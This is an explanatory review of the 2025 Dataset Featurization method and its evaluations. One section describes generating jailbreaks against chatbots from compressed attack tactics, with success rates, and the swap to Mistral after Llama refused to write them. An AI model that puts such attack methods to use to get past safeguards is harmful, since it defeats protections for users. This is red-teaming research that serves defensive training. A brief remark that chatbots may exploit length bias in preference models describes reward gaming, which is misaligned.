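# Dataset Featurization: describing a dataset with plain-language features that help a language model reconstruct it

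## How features were found in text collections before 2025

Dataset Featurization is a method for describing a collection of texts with a short list of plain-language properties, such as "expresses a complaint", each true or false of a given text. One language model proposes the properties, and the method keeps those that most help a second model predict the wording of the texts. Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues introduced the method in *Dataset Featurization* (2025) and tried it on encyclopedia entries, news articles, product reviews, attacks on chatbots and records of which responses people prefer.

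Michal Bravansky and Suhas Hariharan listed University College London as their affiliation, Vaclav Kubon listed Delft University of Technology, and Robert Kirk listed the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. Bravansky also listed the ERA Fellowship, an AI safety research programme that supported the work with money and advice. The four authors posted the first version of the paper on 24 February 2025 and a revised version on 29 May 2025.

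### The problem and the measure

Dataset featurization is meant for an analyst who has thousands of mixed, unlabeled texts, such as a shop's customer reviews or people's questions to a chatbot, and no time to read them all. No single description fits all the texts, so the analyst wants a short list of properties, which will overlap.

Take four product reviews. One is two lines of praise for a kettle, and another is a long complaint about a kettle. A third reviewer dismisses a novel in a sentence, while a fourth admires a novel over several paragraphs. Product, tone and length all vary, and they cut across one another:

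| Review | "is about a kitchen appliance" | "expresses a complaint" | "is several paragraphs long" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle, short praise | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Kettle, long complaint | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Novel, short complaint | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Novel, long praise | 0 | 0 | 1 |

There are three ways to split four reviews into two pairs, and here each one matches a real property of the texts.

Each column of the table is a feature, which Bravansky and colleagues define as a function φ that takes a text and returns 1 or 0. To compute it, a language model reads a statement and the text and decides whether the statement is true of the text. In practice, the feature therefore means whatever the model takes the statement to mean. Bravansky and colleagues warn that a statement can mislead people who read it without context.

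Anyone can write down features. The hard part is telling a good list from a bad one when there are no labels to check against, and for this the method uses perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. The model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each next token a probability. For a text x of T tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

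If the model gives every token of the kettle complaint a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4; if the model first sees the complaint's true features and the probabilities rise to 1/2, it drops to 2. (A real change would be far less tidy.) For a whole dataset of N texts, Bravansky and colleagues average over texts:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathrm{PPL}\big(x^{(n)}\mid\phi(x^{(n)})\big).$$

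Averaging this way gives the one-sentence review the same weight as the long ones, which would otherwise dominate. The task is called reconstruction, though the model only has to score existing texts, not generate new ones.

### Groups first, names afterwards

The older way to find features in an unlabelled text collection is to group similar texts and then name the groups. A neural network turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. A clustering algorithm then groups nearby embeddings. The common k-means algorithm starts from k points in the space, assigns each embedding to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of the embeddings assigned to it, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Once the groups are formed, a person or a program examines each one and names it.

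With k set to 2, the four reviews would probably be grouped into kettles and novels. *Concept Induction* (Lam, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) points out that embedding distances tend to follow surface similarity of wording, and reviews of kettles share a vocabulary. The description then leaves out tone and length. With k set to 4, each review is its own cluster, and the description is as long as the data. Neither value is wrong, and the algorithm gives no reason to prefer one.

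Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA), the classic topic model, lets a document mix several topics, but each topic is a distribution over words, and the analyst has to guess its meaning from the most probable ones. In *Explaining Datasets in Words*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran LDA on questions to ChatGPT, and one topic came out as "ar prompt description detailed". They had to read the underlying texts to find that these were requests for image-generation prompts. BERTopic, a popular package that clusters embeddings and labels each cluster with keywords, has a similar weakness. On a set of misogynistic posts, it gave Lam and colleagues "women, power, female". These keywords are relevant but give little help to an analyst who wants to know what the posts say about women in power.

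From 2023 on, researchers used language models to name the groups, and some also used them to do the grouping. In *TopicGPT* (Pham, Hoyle and colleagues, 2023), a model starts with two example topics written by a person and reads a sample of documents one by one. For each document, it either picks a topic already on the list or adds a new one. The system then finds pairs of topics with similar embeddings, has the model merge near-duplicates, and drops topics that came up rarely. In a second stage, a model assigns topics to the remaining documents and quotes a supporting passage.

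TopicGPT scored 0.74 for purity on Wikipedia articles, compared with 0.64 for LDA. Purity measures agreement with human labels and runs from about 0 to 1. The gap was smaller on summaries of US Congressional bills, where TopicGPT scored 0.57 and LDA 0.52. Pham and colleagues allowed only one topic per document in these tests because each document had one human label. They then examined five documents where TopicGPT and the human labels disagreed, and judged that each could reasonably take several topics. When they let the model assign more than one, it gave both its original topic and the human label for three of the five. Five documents is a very small sample, but the result is consistent with the one-topic limit having caused the disagreements.

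GoalEx, a 2023 system by Wang and colleagues, selects descriptions so that each document falls under roughly one of them. Pham and colleagues object that this can discard topics that often occur together but mean different things. For example, if most of the kitchen appliance reviews in a collection are complaints, GoalEx might drop either "is about a kitchen appliance" or "expresses a complaint".

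LLooM, the system in *Concept Induction*, produces output most like the table above. A model first condenses each text into bullet points of a few words. The system then clusters the bullets from all the texts together, so one text can contribute to several clusters. A stronger model reads each cluster and writes concepts, each with a name and a question for deciding whether a new text fits, such as "Does the example critique or challenge traditional gender roles or expectations?" Because clusters are noisy, Lam and colleagues ask the model for patterns that some of the items share, not necessarily all. Finally, a model scores every text on every concept, and a threshold turns the scores into a grid of ones and zeros.

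In four trial analyses, LLooM's concepts covered 93% of the texts on average, against 77.7% for BERTopic. A run cost $1.44, about 80% of it for scoring, which any method with yes/no features needs in some form. LLooM can also run again on texts that no concept fits, or that only very broad concepts fit. These reruns are meant to improve coverage, which is a rather weak test. If a shop sells a dozen kinds of goods, twelve concepts naming the goods will cover every review, and nothing then prompts LLooM to look for tone or length.

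*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) applied the cluster-then-name method to conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. Clio first extracts "facets" from each conversation, such as its language, its number of turns or the task the user set. It then embeds one facet, clusters the embeddings with k-means, has a model write a title and summary for each cluster, and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. In one million conversations, the largest top-level category was web and mobile development, which made up over 10% of the total. A run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

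The accuracy check used 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics. Clio recovered the categories with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Tamkin and colleagues call this a reconstruction evaluation, but it measures only how well Clio reconstructs the distribution of topics, not the wording of the conversations. The result is good evidence that Clio finds topics when the analyst asks for them. The analyst still has to choose the facet. Someone who asks which product each review is about will learn that the products include kettles and novels, but won't learn about the reviews' tone without asking about that too. To protect privacy, Clio also discards clusters that come from too few accounts, so it loses some rare patterns.

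Bravansky and colleagues criticise this whole family of methods for "rigid cluster assignments" and for depending on settings such as the number of clusters. This criticism fits k-means, GoalEx and Clio's main view, but it is too strong for LLooM, and for TopicGPT when the model may assign several topics to a text. However, neither LLooM nor TopicGPT measures how much a reader can learn about the texts from a list of concepts.

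### Differences between two sets of texts

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (2022), by Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues, compares two collections of texts and searches for a statement that is true more often of one than of the other, such as "is military-related". The method was meant to answer practical questions like what kind of input activates a given neuron, how training data differ from test data, and how opinion on Twitter changed over a year. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (2023) extended the approach to let users specify what kind of difference to look for.

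A candidate statement now has a clear score, the difference between how often it holds in each set, but somebody has to supply the two sets. If an analyst puts the complaints in one set and the praise in the other, a system of this kind should find "expresses a complaint", which is a distinction the analyst has already made. Comparing all four reviews with random web pages would not help much either, because the likely answer, "is a product review", is true of all four and doesn't show how they differ.

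### *Explaining Datasets in Words*

The 2024 paper by Zhong and colleagues is the nearest relative of Dataset Featurization, and the two share their notation. It too starts from yes/no statements that a language model evaluates, which it calls predicates. It then builds a probability distribution out of them. Given a list of predicates φ and a weight for each, collected in w, the probability of a text x is

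$$p(x\mid\phi,w)\propto e^{\,w\cdot\phi(x)}.$$

Suppose the predicates are "is about a kitchen appliance", with weight 2, and "expresses a complaint", with weight −1. The praise for the kettle scores 2, the kettle complaint 1, the praise for the novel 0 and the complaint about the novel −1. The probability of drawing each review from the pile is its exponentiated score divided by the sum of all four exponentiated scores, which gives about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. This distribution covers only texts already in the dataset and doesn't model their wording, whereas perplexity under a language model depends on the wording.

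Zhong and colleagues build three statistical models on this base. In the clustering model, each cluster has one predicate and each text belongs to one cluster, with a catch-all for texts that fit no other cluster. In the time-series model, the weights change gradually over time, so an analyst can see a theme grow or fade. The classification model is a logistic regression that predicts known labels from the predicates.

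Finding the predicates is hard because they are strings of words, and gradient descent, the standard way of fitting a model, needs quantities that can change by small steps. The solution is to work in embedding space for a while and come back:

1. Replace each predicate with a direction in the space, and replace its yes/no value on a text with the dot product of that direction and the text's embedding. Gradient descent can now adjust the directions and the weights to fit the data.
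2. Turn each direction into words. The algorithm sorts a sample of texts by their dot product with the direction and asks a language model what kind of text tends to come late in the list. It keeps the five answers whose yes/no values correlate best with the dot products.
3. Find the predicate whose removal would hurt the fit least, optimise a new direction in its place, put that into words, and repeat. The experiments used ten rounds.

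The test measured how well the algorithm recovered topics that human annotators had already assigned. It used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a predicate matches more of the right texts and fewer of the wrong ones. Over five labelled datasets, the clustering model averaged 0.64, compared with 0.62 for GoalEx, which was built specially for this task, and 0.27 for asking a language model directly for predicates. The clustering model's average fell to 0.56 without the embedding-space step and to 0.53 without the repeated refinement.

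Agreement in wording improved much less. GPT-4 gave a score of 1 for the same meaning and 0.5 for a related one, and the full method averaged 0.57, compared with 0.45 for direct prompting. The errors on encyclopedia entries show that this was because the algorithm found sensible groups that differed slightly from the annotators' groups. The closest match to "artist" was "music", and "animal" and "plant" were both matched with "a specific species of plant or animal".

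Zhong and colleagues also applied the classification model to user votes between two 2024 chatbots, Llama-3-70B and Claude-3-Opus, which had similar overall ratings. They found that Llama did better on open-ended or thought-provoking questions and worse on questions that were technical or contained code. This matched a manual analysis by the people who ran the voting site.

They report that the method is slow, because a language model must check every candidate against every text, and that the predicates are sometimes redundant. The method also relies on the embeddings and performs worse when these are uninformative. Properties that the embeddings barely record, possibly including the length of a review, would be hard to find.

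The larger gap concerns unlabelled data. The classification model needs labels and the time-series model needs texts in order, so only the clustering model works on a plain collection of reviews, and it puts each review in just one group. *LLM-Driven Feature Discovery*, a later Alignment Forum post about a simpler method, lists as an advantage that its procedure needs no target to optimise the directions against. This comparison is not quite fair to the clustering model, which needs only the texts.

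### Reconstruction before language models

The idea of judging features by how well they rebuild the text is more than a decade old. In *Compressive Feature Learning* (2013), Paskov, West and colleagues chose features by compressing the documents. Each feature is a sequence of up to five words. A dictionary stores the chosen sequences, and pointers record where to paste each one to restore every document exactly. The compressed size is the total length of the stored sequences in words, plus a fixed amount λ for each pointer.

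Their toy example is the string "manamana", with each letter standing for a word. If λ is 1, a dictionary of the three single letters costs 3 and needs eight pointers, 11 in all. Storing the whole string costs 8 plus one pointer, or 9. Storing "mana" and pasting it twice costs 4 + 2 = 6 and wins. With free pointers the single letters would win, and with very expensive ones the whole string would. In general the method solves

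$$\min_{w}\;\sum_i d_i w_i+\sum_{s}c(s)\max_{i\in J(s)}w_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad Xw\ge 1,\; w_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

The vector w records which pointers are in use, d gives the penalty for using each one, c(s) is the penalty for storing sequence s, and J(s) is the set of pointers that paste s. The constraint ensures that the pointers restore every word. Solving this problem exactly is impractical for large collections, so Paskov and colleagues solve a series of easier problems that allow fractional values of w and push them towards 0 or 1.

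They tested the features mainly on about 19,000 messages from 20 internet newsgroups. Compression cut the features from millions to tens of thousands, and a classifier trained on the smaller set sorted messages as accurately as one trained on all of them. The features were selected without labels, only for how compactly they could rebuild the text, but they still carried the information the classifier needed. Dataset Featurization also assumes that features chosen to reconstruct text will be useful for later tasks.

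A sequence of words is still a poor way to express tone. One unhappy customer writes that the lid snapped off and another that the plot went nowhere, and the two complaints share no phrase. Bravansky and colleagues can use the feature "expresses a complaint" because a language model can judge whether it applies to a text and use it to better predict the next word. Perplexity is also related to compression. Under an ideal code, a perplexity of 4 corresponds to two bits per token, and a perplexity of 2 to one bit. However, Paskov and colleagues apply a penalty for every dictionary entry, whereas the perplexity score includes no penalty for the features themselves. The list of features therefore stays short only if their number is capped or if the search stops when no further feature lowers the perplexity.

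## How the method chooses features, and its test on labelled datasets

Bravansky and colleagues use a language model to write a large pool of candidate features, then run a search that picks a few of them. This is simpler than the method of Zhong and colleagues, who searched for predicates by way of embedding space. In Bravansky and colleagues' tests on labelled data, the pool started at 2,500 features for 500 texts, and the search kept at most 50.

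### Building the pool

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, writes the candidate features. For each text in the dataset, the program draws five others at random, shows GPT-4o all six, and asks for five features, each ten words or fewer, that distinguish the selected text from the rest. The prompt lists aspects to consider, including content, structure, tone, level of detail, length and vocabulary, and encourages the model to be creative. For the long kettle complaint, GPT-4o might offer "is about a kitchen appliance", "expresses a complaint", and a more specific feature about the lid.

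In a dataset of product reviews, the statement "is a product review" would probably help a model predict every text, so a search guided by perplexity alone might well choose it first, even though it doesn't distinguish one review from another. Asking for contrasts with the comparison texts should keep most such statements out of the pool.

Many of the 2,500 candidates repeat one another, since every review of a kitchen appliance can lead to much the same statement. The program embeds the candidates, uses k-means to group them into as many clusters as there are texts, and keeps one at random from each cluster. Bravansky and colleagues credit this approach to Findeis and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Clustering plays a smaller role here than in the older methods because it groups only the statements, not the texts, so a review can still have any number of features. But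 someone still had to choose the number of clusters, and a random draw can keep the worse worded of two duplicates.

GPT-4o then judges whether each of the 500 remaining features is true or false of each text, with ten features per call. It is instructed to answer every time, "even if you are unsure". The program drops features that are true of fewer than 5% of the texts, here fewer than 25. Finding rarer patterns would require a lower cutoff.

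### Choosing by perplexity

A smaller model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, does the scoring. For each text, the program writes a prompt with a fixed description of the task, followed by only the features that are true of that text, one per line. For the short praise of the kettle, the prompt would include "is about a kitchen appliance" and nothing about complaints. The program then measures Llama's perplexity on the text.

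The search starts with an empty feature set φ. In each round it tries every remaining candidate in the pool C and adds the one that leaves the dataset D with the lowest mean perplexity:

$$F^{*}=\arg\min_{F\in\mathcal{C}\setminus\phi}\mathrm{PPL}(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi\cup\{F\}),\qquad \phi\leftarrow\phi\cup\{F^{*}\}.$$

It stops when φ reaches the size the analyst asked for, or earlier if even the best candidate fails to lower the perplexity.

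The pseudocode in the paper's appendix reverses both comparisons. Anyone who followed it literally would add the feature that raises perplexity most, and would stop once no feature raised it. This is almost certainly a slip, because the formula and the prose in the main text both treat lower perplexity as better. The comparisons would be correct for log-likelihood, where higher is better.

### What the average favours

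Suppose a dataset has two texts, one hard to predict and one easy. Feature A is true only of the hard text, and feature B only of the easy one.

| Feature in the prompt | Perplexity of hard text | Perplexity of easy text | Mean perplexity | Mean of log perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 5 | 22.5 | 2.65 |
| A | 30 | 5 | 17.5 | 2.51 |
| B | 40 | 3 | 21.5 | 2.39 |

The method picks A because its average perplexity is 17.5, lower than B's 21.5. But A cuts the perplexity of the hard text by 25%, saving about 0.4 bits per token, while B cuts the perplexity of the easy text by 40%, saving about 0.7. A rule that averaged the logarithms of the perplexities would pick B.

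The method's rule therefore favours features of texts that are hard to predict. A handful of reviews full of slang or broken formatting could lead it to choose features that describe them before features that are more informative about the ordinary reviews. The mean of the logarithms would also give each text equal weight, but Bravansky and colleagues don't compare the two rules, so it is unclear how much the choice matters on real data.

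Short texts probably get an advantage too. The feature "is about a kitchen appliance" helps most before the word "kettle" appears, because after that the model can infer the subject from the text. If the feature raises a review's total log-probability by 5 (using natural logarithms) regardless of the review's length, perplexity falls by 22% for a 20-token review but only 1% for a 500-token review.

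### Cost

For 500 texts, the method makes 500 calls to GPT-4o to propose features. Judging each text against 500 features then takes 50 calls, or 25,000 calls for all the texts.

The search is larger still. It has 500 candidates to try in the first round, 499 in the second and so on, and it tries each of them on all 500 texts. Choosing 50 features could take

$$500\sum_{k=0}^{49}(500-k)=11{,}887{,}500$$

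scorings, or about 11.9 million. This is a ceiling, because the 5% cutoff shrinks the pool and the search may stop early. Each scoring is also fairly cheap, because the model is small.

Caching avoids much of the remaining scoring. The prompt leaves out features that are false of a text, so when the search tries "expresses a complaint", the prompt changes only for the complaints. The program can reuse the stored scores for the other reviews. A feature true of 5% of the texts then needs 25 new scorings instead of 500. If the candidates were true of a fifth of the texts on average, the total would drop to about 2.4 million scorings.

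### Why the search can miss the best set

There are roughly 10^69 ways to choose 50 features from 500, too many to try. The method therefore uses a greedy search, which picks the best next feature at each step and never revisits earlier choices.

Suppose a dataset has six reviews, three of kettles and three of novels. "Is about a kettle" is true of the first three, "is about a novel" is true of the last three, and "mentions a gift" is true of four, two of each product. Suppose also that a review has a perplexity of 5 if the prompt contains at least one feature that is true of it, and 10 otherwise. The search picks the gift feature first because it lowers the mean perplexity to 6.67, while either product feature would lower it only to 7.5. Adding a product feature then lowers the mean to 5.83, with one review still at 10. The two product features together would have given 5. If the analyst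 allows a third feature, the search also reaches 5, but the gift feature is then redundant.

The search can also stop too soon if two features would help together but neither helps alone. The method of Zhong and colleagues can correct some early mistakes because it repeatedly removes its least useful predicate and looks for a replacement. The method of Bravansky and colleagues has no such step, and they acknowledge that it may settle on a local optimum, a set that no single step improves although a better one exists.

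### The test on labelled texts

To find out whether the chosen features are any good, Bravansky and colleagues took texts that already had category labels, hid the labels from the method, and checked how much of the labelling the features recovered. They used three sources:

- DBpedia, a structured dataset drawn from Wikipedia, with the second level of its category hierarchy as labels.
- The New York Times Annotated Corpus, which has 1.8 million articles from 1987 to 2007 and tags that people reviewed by hand.
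- Amazon customer reviews, labelled by type of product, such as books, fashion or beauty.

The researchers kept only entries between 100 and 10,000 characters long. From each source they built three separate subsets, each with five classes of 100 texts, and averaged the results over the three. In February 2025, Bravansky posted data from the project on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

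The test has three measures. Class coverage is the highest correlation between any feature's truth values and membership of a class, averaged over the five classes. If a feature is true of 80 of the 100 book reviews and of nothing else, its correlation with that class is about 0.87. Class prediction accuracy, which the paper calls "reconstruction accuracy", is the accuracy of a logistic regression that predicts a text's class from all the features together. The regression trains on four fifths of the texts and predicts the rest, and this is repeated five times. Guessing would score 20%. Semantic preservation is the number of classes, out of five, for which Claude Haiku 3.5 decides that the class and at least one feature "share the same meaning".

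The main comparison is with a prompting baseline, in which GPT-4o received 100 randomly chosen texts in a single prompt and wrote 50 features. This baseline is rather weak in one way, because it used only a fifth of the texts and a single call, while the full method used 500 calls for proposals alone. It also had an advantage, because its prompt asked for features related to topics and the hidden labels were mostly topics. The full method was given no such hint.

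Bravansky and colleagues also tested the method's intermediate results. The table below shows class prediction accuracy. "Proposals only" is a random sample of GPT-4o's raw candidates, and "after clustering" is a random sample of the candidates left after clustering and the 5% cutoff.

| Dataset | Features kept | Prompting baseline | Proposals only | After clustering | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
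| DBpedia | 10 | 94.8% | 89.6% | 84.9% | 98.6% |
| DBpedia | 20 | 98.0% | 91.6% | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| DBpedia | 50 | 99.5% | 94.8% | 98.7% | 99.4% |
| New York Times | 10 | 54.7% | 56.1% | 63.3% | 73.1% |
| New York Times | 20 | 62.7% | 66.8% | 74.9% | 85.1% |
| New York Times | 50 | 73.1% | 73.6% | 84.7% | 86.5% |
| Amazon | 10 | 59.0% | 44.6% | 44.5% | 62.8% |
| Amazon | 20 | 62.9% | 47.0% | 58.1% | 73.5% |
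| Amazon | 50 | 73.6% | 56.1% | 68.9% | 76.8% |

With 50 features, the full method has a large lead on the Times articles, 86.5% against 73.1%, and a small one on the Amazon reviews, 76.8% against 73.6%. On DBpedia the two are nearly level at 99.4% and 99.5%, with little room left to improve. The paper's claim that the method wins on every metric and dataset is slightly too strong, since it trails by 0.1 points on DBpedia. Its lead in class coverage with 50 features is also largest on the Times articles, at 0.723 against 0.546, compared with 0.632 against 0.585 on Amazon and 0.929 against 0.911 on DBpedia.

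The method looks better when the list has to be short. On the Times articles, its first 10 features predict the classes as well as all 50 from the baseline. On the Amazon data, its first 20 do almost as well as the baseline's 50. For an analyst who intends to read the list, this matters more than a few points of accuracy when the list is long.

Bravansky and colleagues measure this by counting how many features each approach needs to reach 95% of its own best score and stay there. For class coverage, they write that the baseline needs 2.5 times as many features as the full method, but their table gives ratios of 2.2, 2.3 and 1.6 for the three datasets, which average about 2. For class prediction accuracy, they report a factor of 2, which matches the table.

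### Which stage does the work

The perplexity-based selection is needed to beat the baseline on the Amazon data but not on the Times data, although Bravansky and colleagues call it "crucial for surpassing the baseline" in general. On Amazon, the clustered features fall short of the baseline at every size, and only the full method passes it. On the Times data, a random sample of 50 clustered features already reaches 84.7%, more than 11 points above the baseline, and selection adds another 1.8 points.

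Selection helps most when few features are kept. With 10 features, it adds 13.7 points on DBpedia, 9.8 on the Times data and 18.3 on Amazon. With 50, the gains shrink to 0.7, 1.8 and 7.9. This is to be expected, since 50 features drawn at random from a decent pool will usually include something useful about every class, while 10 often won't.

The gain from clustering is harder to interpret because the same stage also applies the 5% cutoff. Clustering removes duplicates, while the cutoff removes raw proposals that are true of only one or two texts and are nearly useless for predicting a class of 100. The improvement from 73.6% to 84.7% on the Times data could come from either. Testing the cutoff without clustering would have separated their effects.

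### Sensitivity to the baseline's prompt

Bravansky and colleagues first tried a more general prompt, which asked GPT-4o for 50 features of the texts without mentioning topics. They report that it did poorly and that the prompt about topics, which they adopted, did significantly better. On Amazon, the topic prompt did much better, scoring 73.6% against 58.7% with 50 features. But on the Times articles, the general prompt scored higher, with 78.7% against 73.1%. The full method's lead on the Times data is 13.4 points over the topic prompt but only 7.8 over the general one.

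The general prompt is arguably the fairer comparison, because neither method then uses the fact that the labels are topics. The full method beats the general prompt on all three datasets, by 18 points on Amazon. The result supports one of the paper's criticisms of prompting, that the analyst has to find the right prompt for each dataset without labels to check it against.

### Features that predict a class without naming it

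The results were weaker on semantic preservation. With 50 features, the full method matched 10 of the 15 classes across the three DBpedia subsets, 8 of 15 on Amazon and only 2 of 15 on the Times data. The baseline matched 2, 4 and none. So on the Times articles, a classifier could usually predict the category from the features, but a person reading them would seldom find it stated.

Some of this may be due to the judge, Claude Haiku. On DBpedia, the baseline's best features had an average correlation of 0.91 with the classes, but the judge accepted a match for only 2 of the 15. Features that track a class this closely are usually about the class, so the judge was probably too strict about wording. The low score on the Times data is still a reason for caution about reading the features as a list of the dataset's categories. Several features can each capture part of a category, and the logistic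 regression can combine them in a way that a reader can't easily do by eye.

### Limits of yes/no features and single runs

Bravansky and colleagues name two restrictions that follow from the form of the features. First, a feature can only be true or false, which suits "expresses a complaint" but not a price or a star rating. A review's length has to become something like "is several paragraphs long", with the cutoff left to the model. Second, the method can't represent a hierarchy. If the list contains both "is about a kettle" and "is about a kitchen appliance", it doesn't record that the first implies the second.

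The other restriction is that the search learns only from texts where a feature is true. The absence of a complaint in a review may be quite informative, but it can affect the score only if GPT-4o happened to propose a separate feature such as "contains no criticism". Bravansky and colleagues used Llama without further training, but they suggest that fine-tuning a model to predict texts from features could improve the selection.

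Two runs on the same reviews can also produce different lists, because the comparison texts, GPT-4o's answers, the starting points for k-means and the draw from each cluster can all vary by chance. Bravansky and colleagues recommend repeating the run, varying its settings or asking experts in the subject to check the result. Their three trials per dataset each used different texts, so the averages don't show how much the list would change between runs on the same data.

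## Jailbreak tactics and preference data as applications

Recovering known labels shows that the features carry information, but an analyst who already has labels has little need for the features. Bravansky and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments, using the features to help a model write attacks on chatbots in one and predict which of two responses people prefer in the other.

### Compressing jailbreak tactics

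A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Developers need many varied jailbreaks to train a model to resist them. One source is WildTeaming, a 2024 system by Jiang and colleagues, who used GPT-4 to extract more than 100,000 tactics from real conversations with chatbots. They grouped similar tactics into 500 clusters, and a language model writes new jailbreaks by combining a few tactics from these clusters.

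Bravansky and colleagues extracted 50 features from 1,000 jailbreaks written this way. They scored perplexity with Mistral 7B Instruct instead of Llama because Llama sometimes refused to produce jailbreaks. They used only the top 20 features, since adding more brought little improvement.

The test used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. For each request, Mistral wrote 30 jailbreaks, each based on four features drawn at random from the 20. For comparison, it wrote another 30 based on tactics from four of WildTeaming's clusters. A classifier judged whether the target model's answer fulfilled the request.

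| Target model | Source of tactics | Success rate | Attempts per success | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 500 clusters | 81.8% | 6.02 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20 features | 83.6% | 9.24 | 60.6 |
| GPT-4o | 500 clusters | 69.2% | 10.08 | 45.9 |
| GPT-4o | 20 features | 71.1% | 9.19 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500 clusters | 44.7% | 11.72 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20 features | 44.7% | 11.96 | 20.9 |

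The success rates are effectively level. With 159 requests, the leads on Gemini and GPT-4o come to three requests each.

The diversity score measures how often 30 attempts yield several different successes. It averages five percentages: the share of requests with at least one distinct success, with at least two, and so on up to five. Two successes count as distinct if the similarity of their embeddings is below 0.75. The 20 features scored slightly higher on GPT-4o and Llama but more than 10 points lower on Gemini. Bravansky and colleagues suggest that the 5% cutoff caused the drop, because it removes rare tactics and Gemini is vulnerable to unusual attacks. They didn't test this by lowering the cutoff.

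The gap may be due more to a lower success rate than to repetitive attacks. On Gemini, a success took about nine attempts with the 20 features and six with the clusters. If fewer attempts succeed, 30 attempts will produce fewer distinct successes even if the successes are just as varied. The average similarity among all successful attacks on Gemini was slightly lower for the 20 features, at 0.532 against 0.542 for the clusters.

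Bravansky and colleagues describe the result as a 25-fold compression of the tactics. The shorter list is useful for anyone who wants to read it, but the result doesn't show that selection by perplexity made the compression possible. They didn't test 20 WildTeaming clusters picked at random or by frequency, which might have done as well, since Mistral receives only four tactics at a time either way. They also didn't report how often Mistral succeeds with no tactics. Five features were already enough for a high success rate, although the attacks then lacked variety. This suggests that the success rate doesn't depend much on the quality of the list.

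A second set of 20 features did somewhat better on Llama. Bravansky and colleagues started from 5,000 harmful jailbreak prompts, kept the 536 that Llama had not refused, and ran the method on those. The success rate rose from 44.7% to 47.8%, or five more successful requests, and the diversity score rose from 20.9 to 23.3. But this version is no longer unsupervised, because Llama's responses determined which prompts were used. The paper gives results only on Llama, so the features may not work as well against other models.

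All three targets are models from 2024, so their success rates are little evidence about current ones. A short list of attack features could still help developers organise defensive training. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* describes a related approach that trains one model to find new jailbreak strategies and another to resist them. The attacker starts from key insights that GPT-4o extracts from research papers on jailbreaks. After one round of training, it succeeded 73% of the time against one defended model and 57% against another. This supports using extracted descriptions of attacks as a starting point, but it doesn't test whether a small set of them is enough.

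### Preference models with named qualities

The second experiment concerns preference data, in which people choose the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers train a preference model on these choices, then train a chatbot to produce responses that the model scores highly. A standard preference model is a neural network that outputs a single number, so it is hard to tell whether it rewards accuracy or merely length. The chatbot may learn to exploit flaws such as a bias toward length.

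Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, built the score from parts that a person can inspect. They wrote down 13 qualities, such as helpfulness, factuality and readability, and had a language model rate each response on each quality from 1 to 10. They added the length of the response as a fourteenth. After rescaling each rating to have mean 0 and variance 1, they fitted a logistic regression to the differences between the two responses:

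$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(\lambda\cdot[\,r(y_1\mid x)-r(y_2\mid x)\,]\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here x is the prompt, r lists the ratings of a response, and λ holds one weight per quality. In one version, "enough detail" had a weight of 0.235. If one response is rated two standard deviations higher on detail than the other and they are equal in everything else, its predicted chance of being preferred is 62%.

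Go and colleagues tested the scores by having a small model write 16 responses to a prompt and a preference model pick the best. Claude 2 compared the pick with a randomly chosen response. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant, the compositional model's picks won 74.2% of the time, compared with 58.8% for a standard preference model built on the same underlying language model. Picks based on a helpfulness rating alone won 70.7%, so most of the gain came from asking a language model for ratings, and splitting the score into 14 parts added only 3.5 percentage points.

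The paper ends by proposing that language models should discover the qualities as well as rate them. Bravansky and colleagues took up this idea.

### Automatic features in place of hand-written ones

To model preferences, the researchers used HH-RLHF and SHP, a dataset of human-written replies to Reddit posts. They sampled 1,000 preferred responses from each dataset and extracted 50 features from each sample. GPT-4 then rated responses on each feature from 1 to 10, whereas features had been treated as true or false during selection. The researchers dropped features whose ratings hardly varied and fitted a linear preference model to the rest.

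| Features | HH-RLHF accuracy | HH-RLHF win rate | SHP accuracy | SHP win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 hand-written | 68.9% | 81% | 65.9% | 56.2% |
| Top 5 automatic | 63.6% | 83% | 61.9% | 65.1% |
| Top 14 automatic | 65.5% | 82% | 65.8% | 68.5% |
| Top 50 automatic | 68.1% | 80% | 67.9% | 55% |

Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which the preference model agrees with the human choice, and guessing would score 50%. With 14 features each, the automatic list matches the hand-written one on SHP and trails it by 3.4 points on HH-RLHF. With 50 features, the automatic list leads by 2 points on SHP and still trails slightly on HH-RLHF. This is a good result for an automatically generated list, but it doesn't support the paper's summary that the automatic features had "superior accuracy" overall.

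The win rates come from a test much like the one Go and colleagues used, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They don't consistently rise with accuracy. On SHP, going from 14 to 50 features raises accuracy by about 2 points but lowers the win rate from 68.5% to 55%, below that of the hand-written list. Bravansky and colleagues say only that they saw no clear improvement from additional features.

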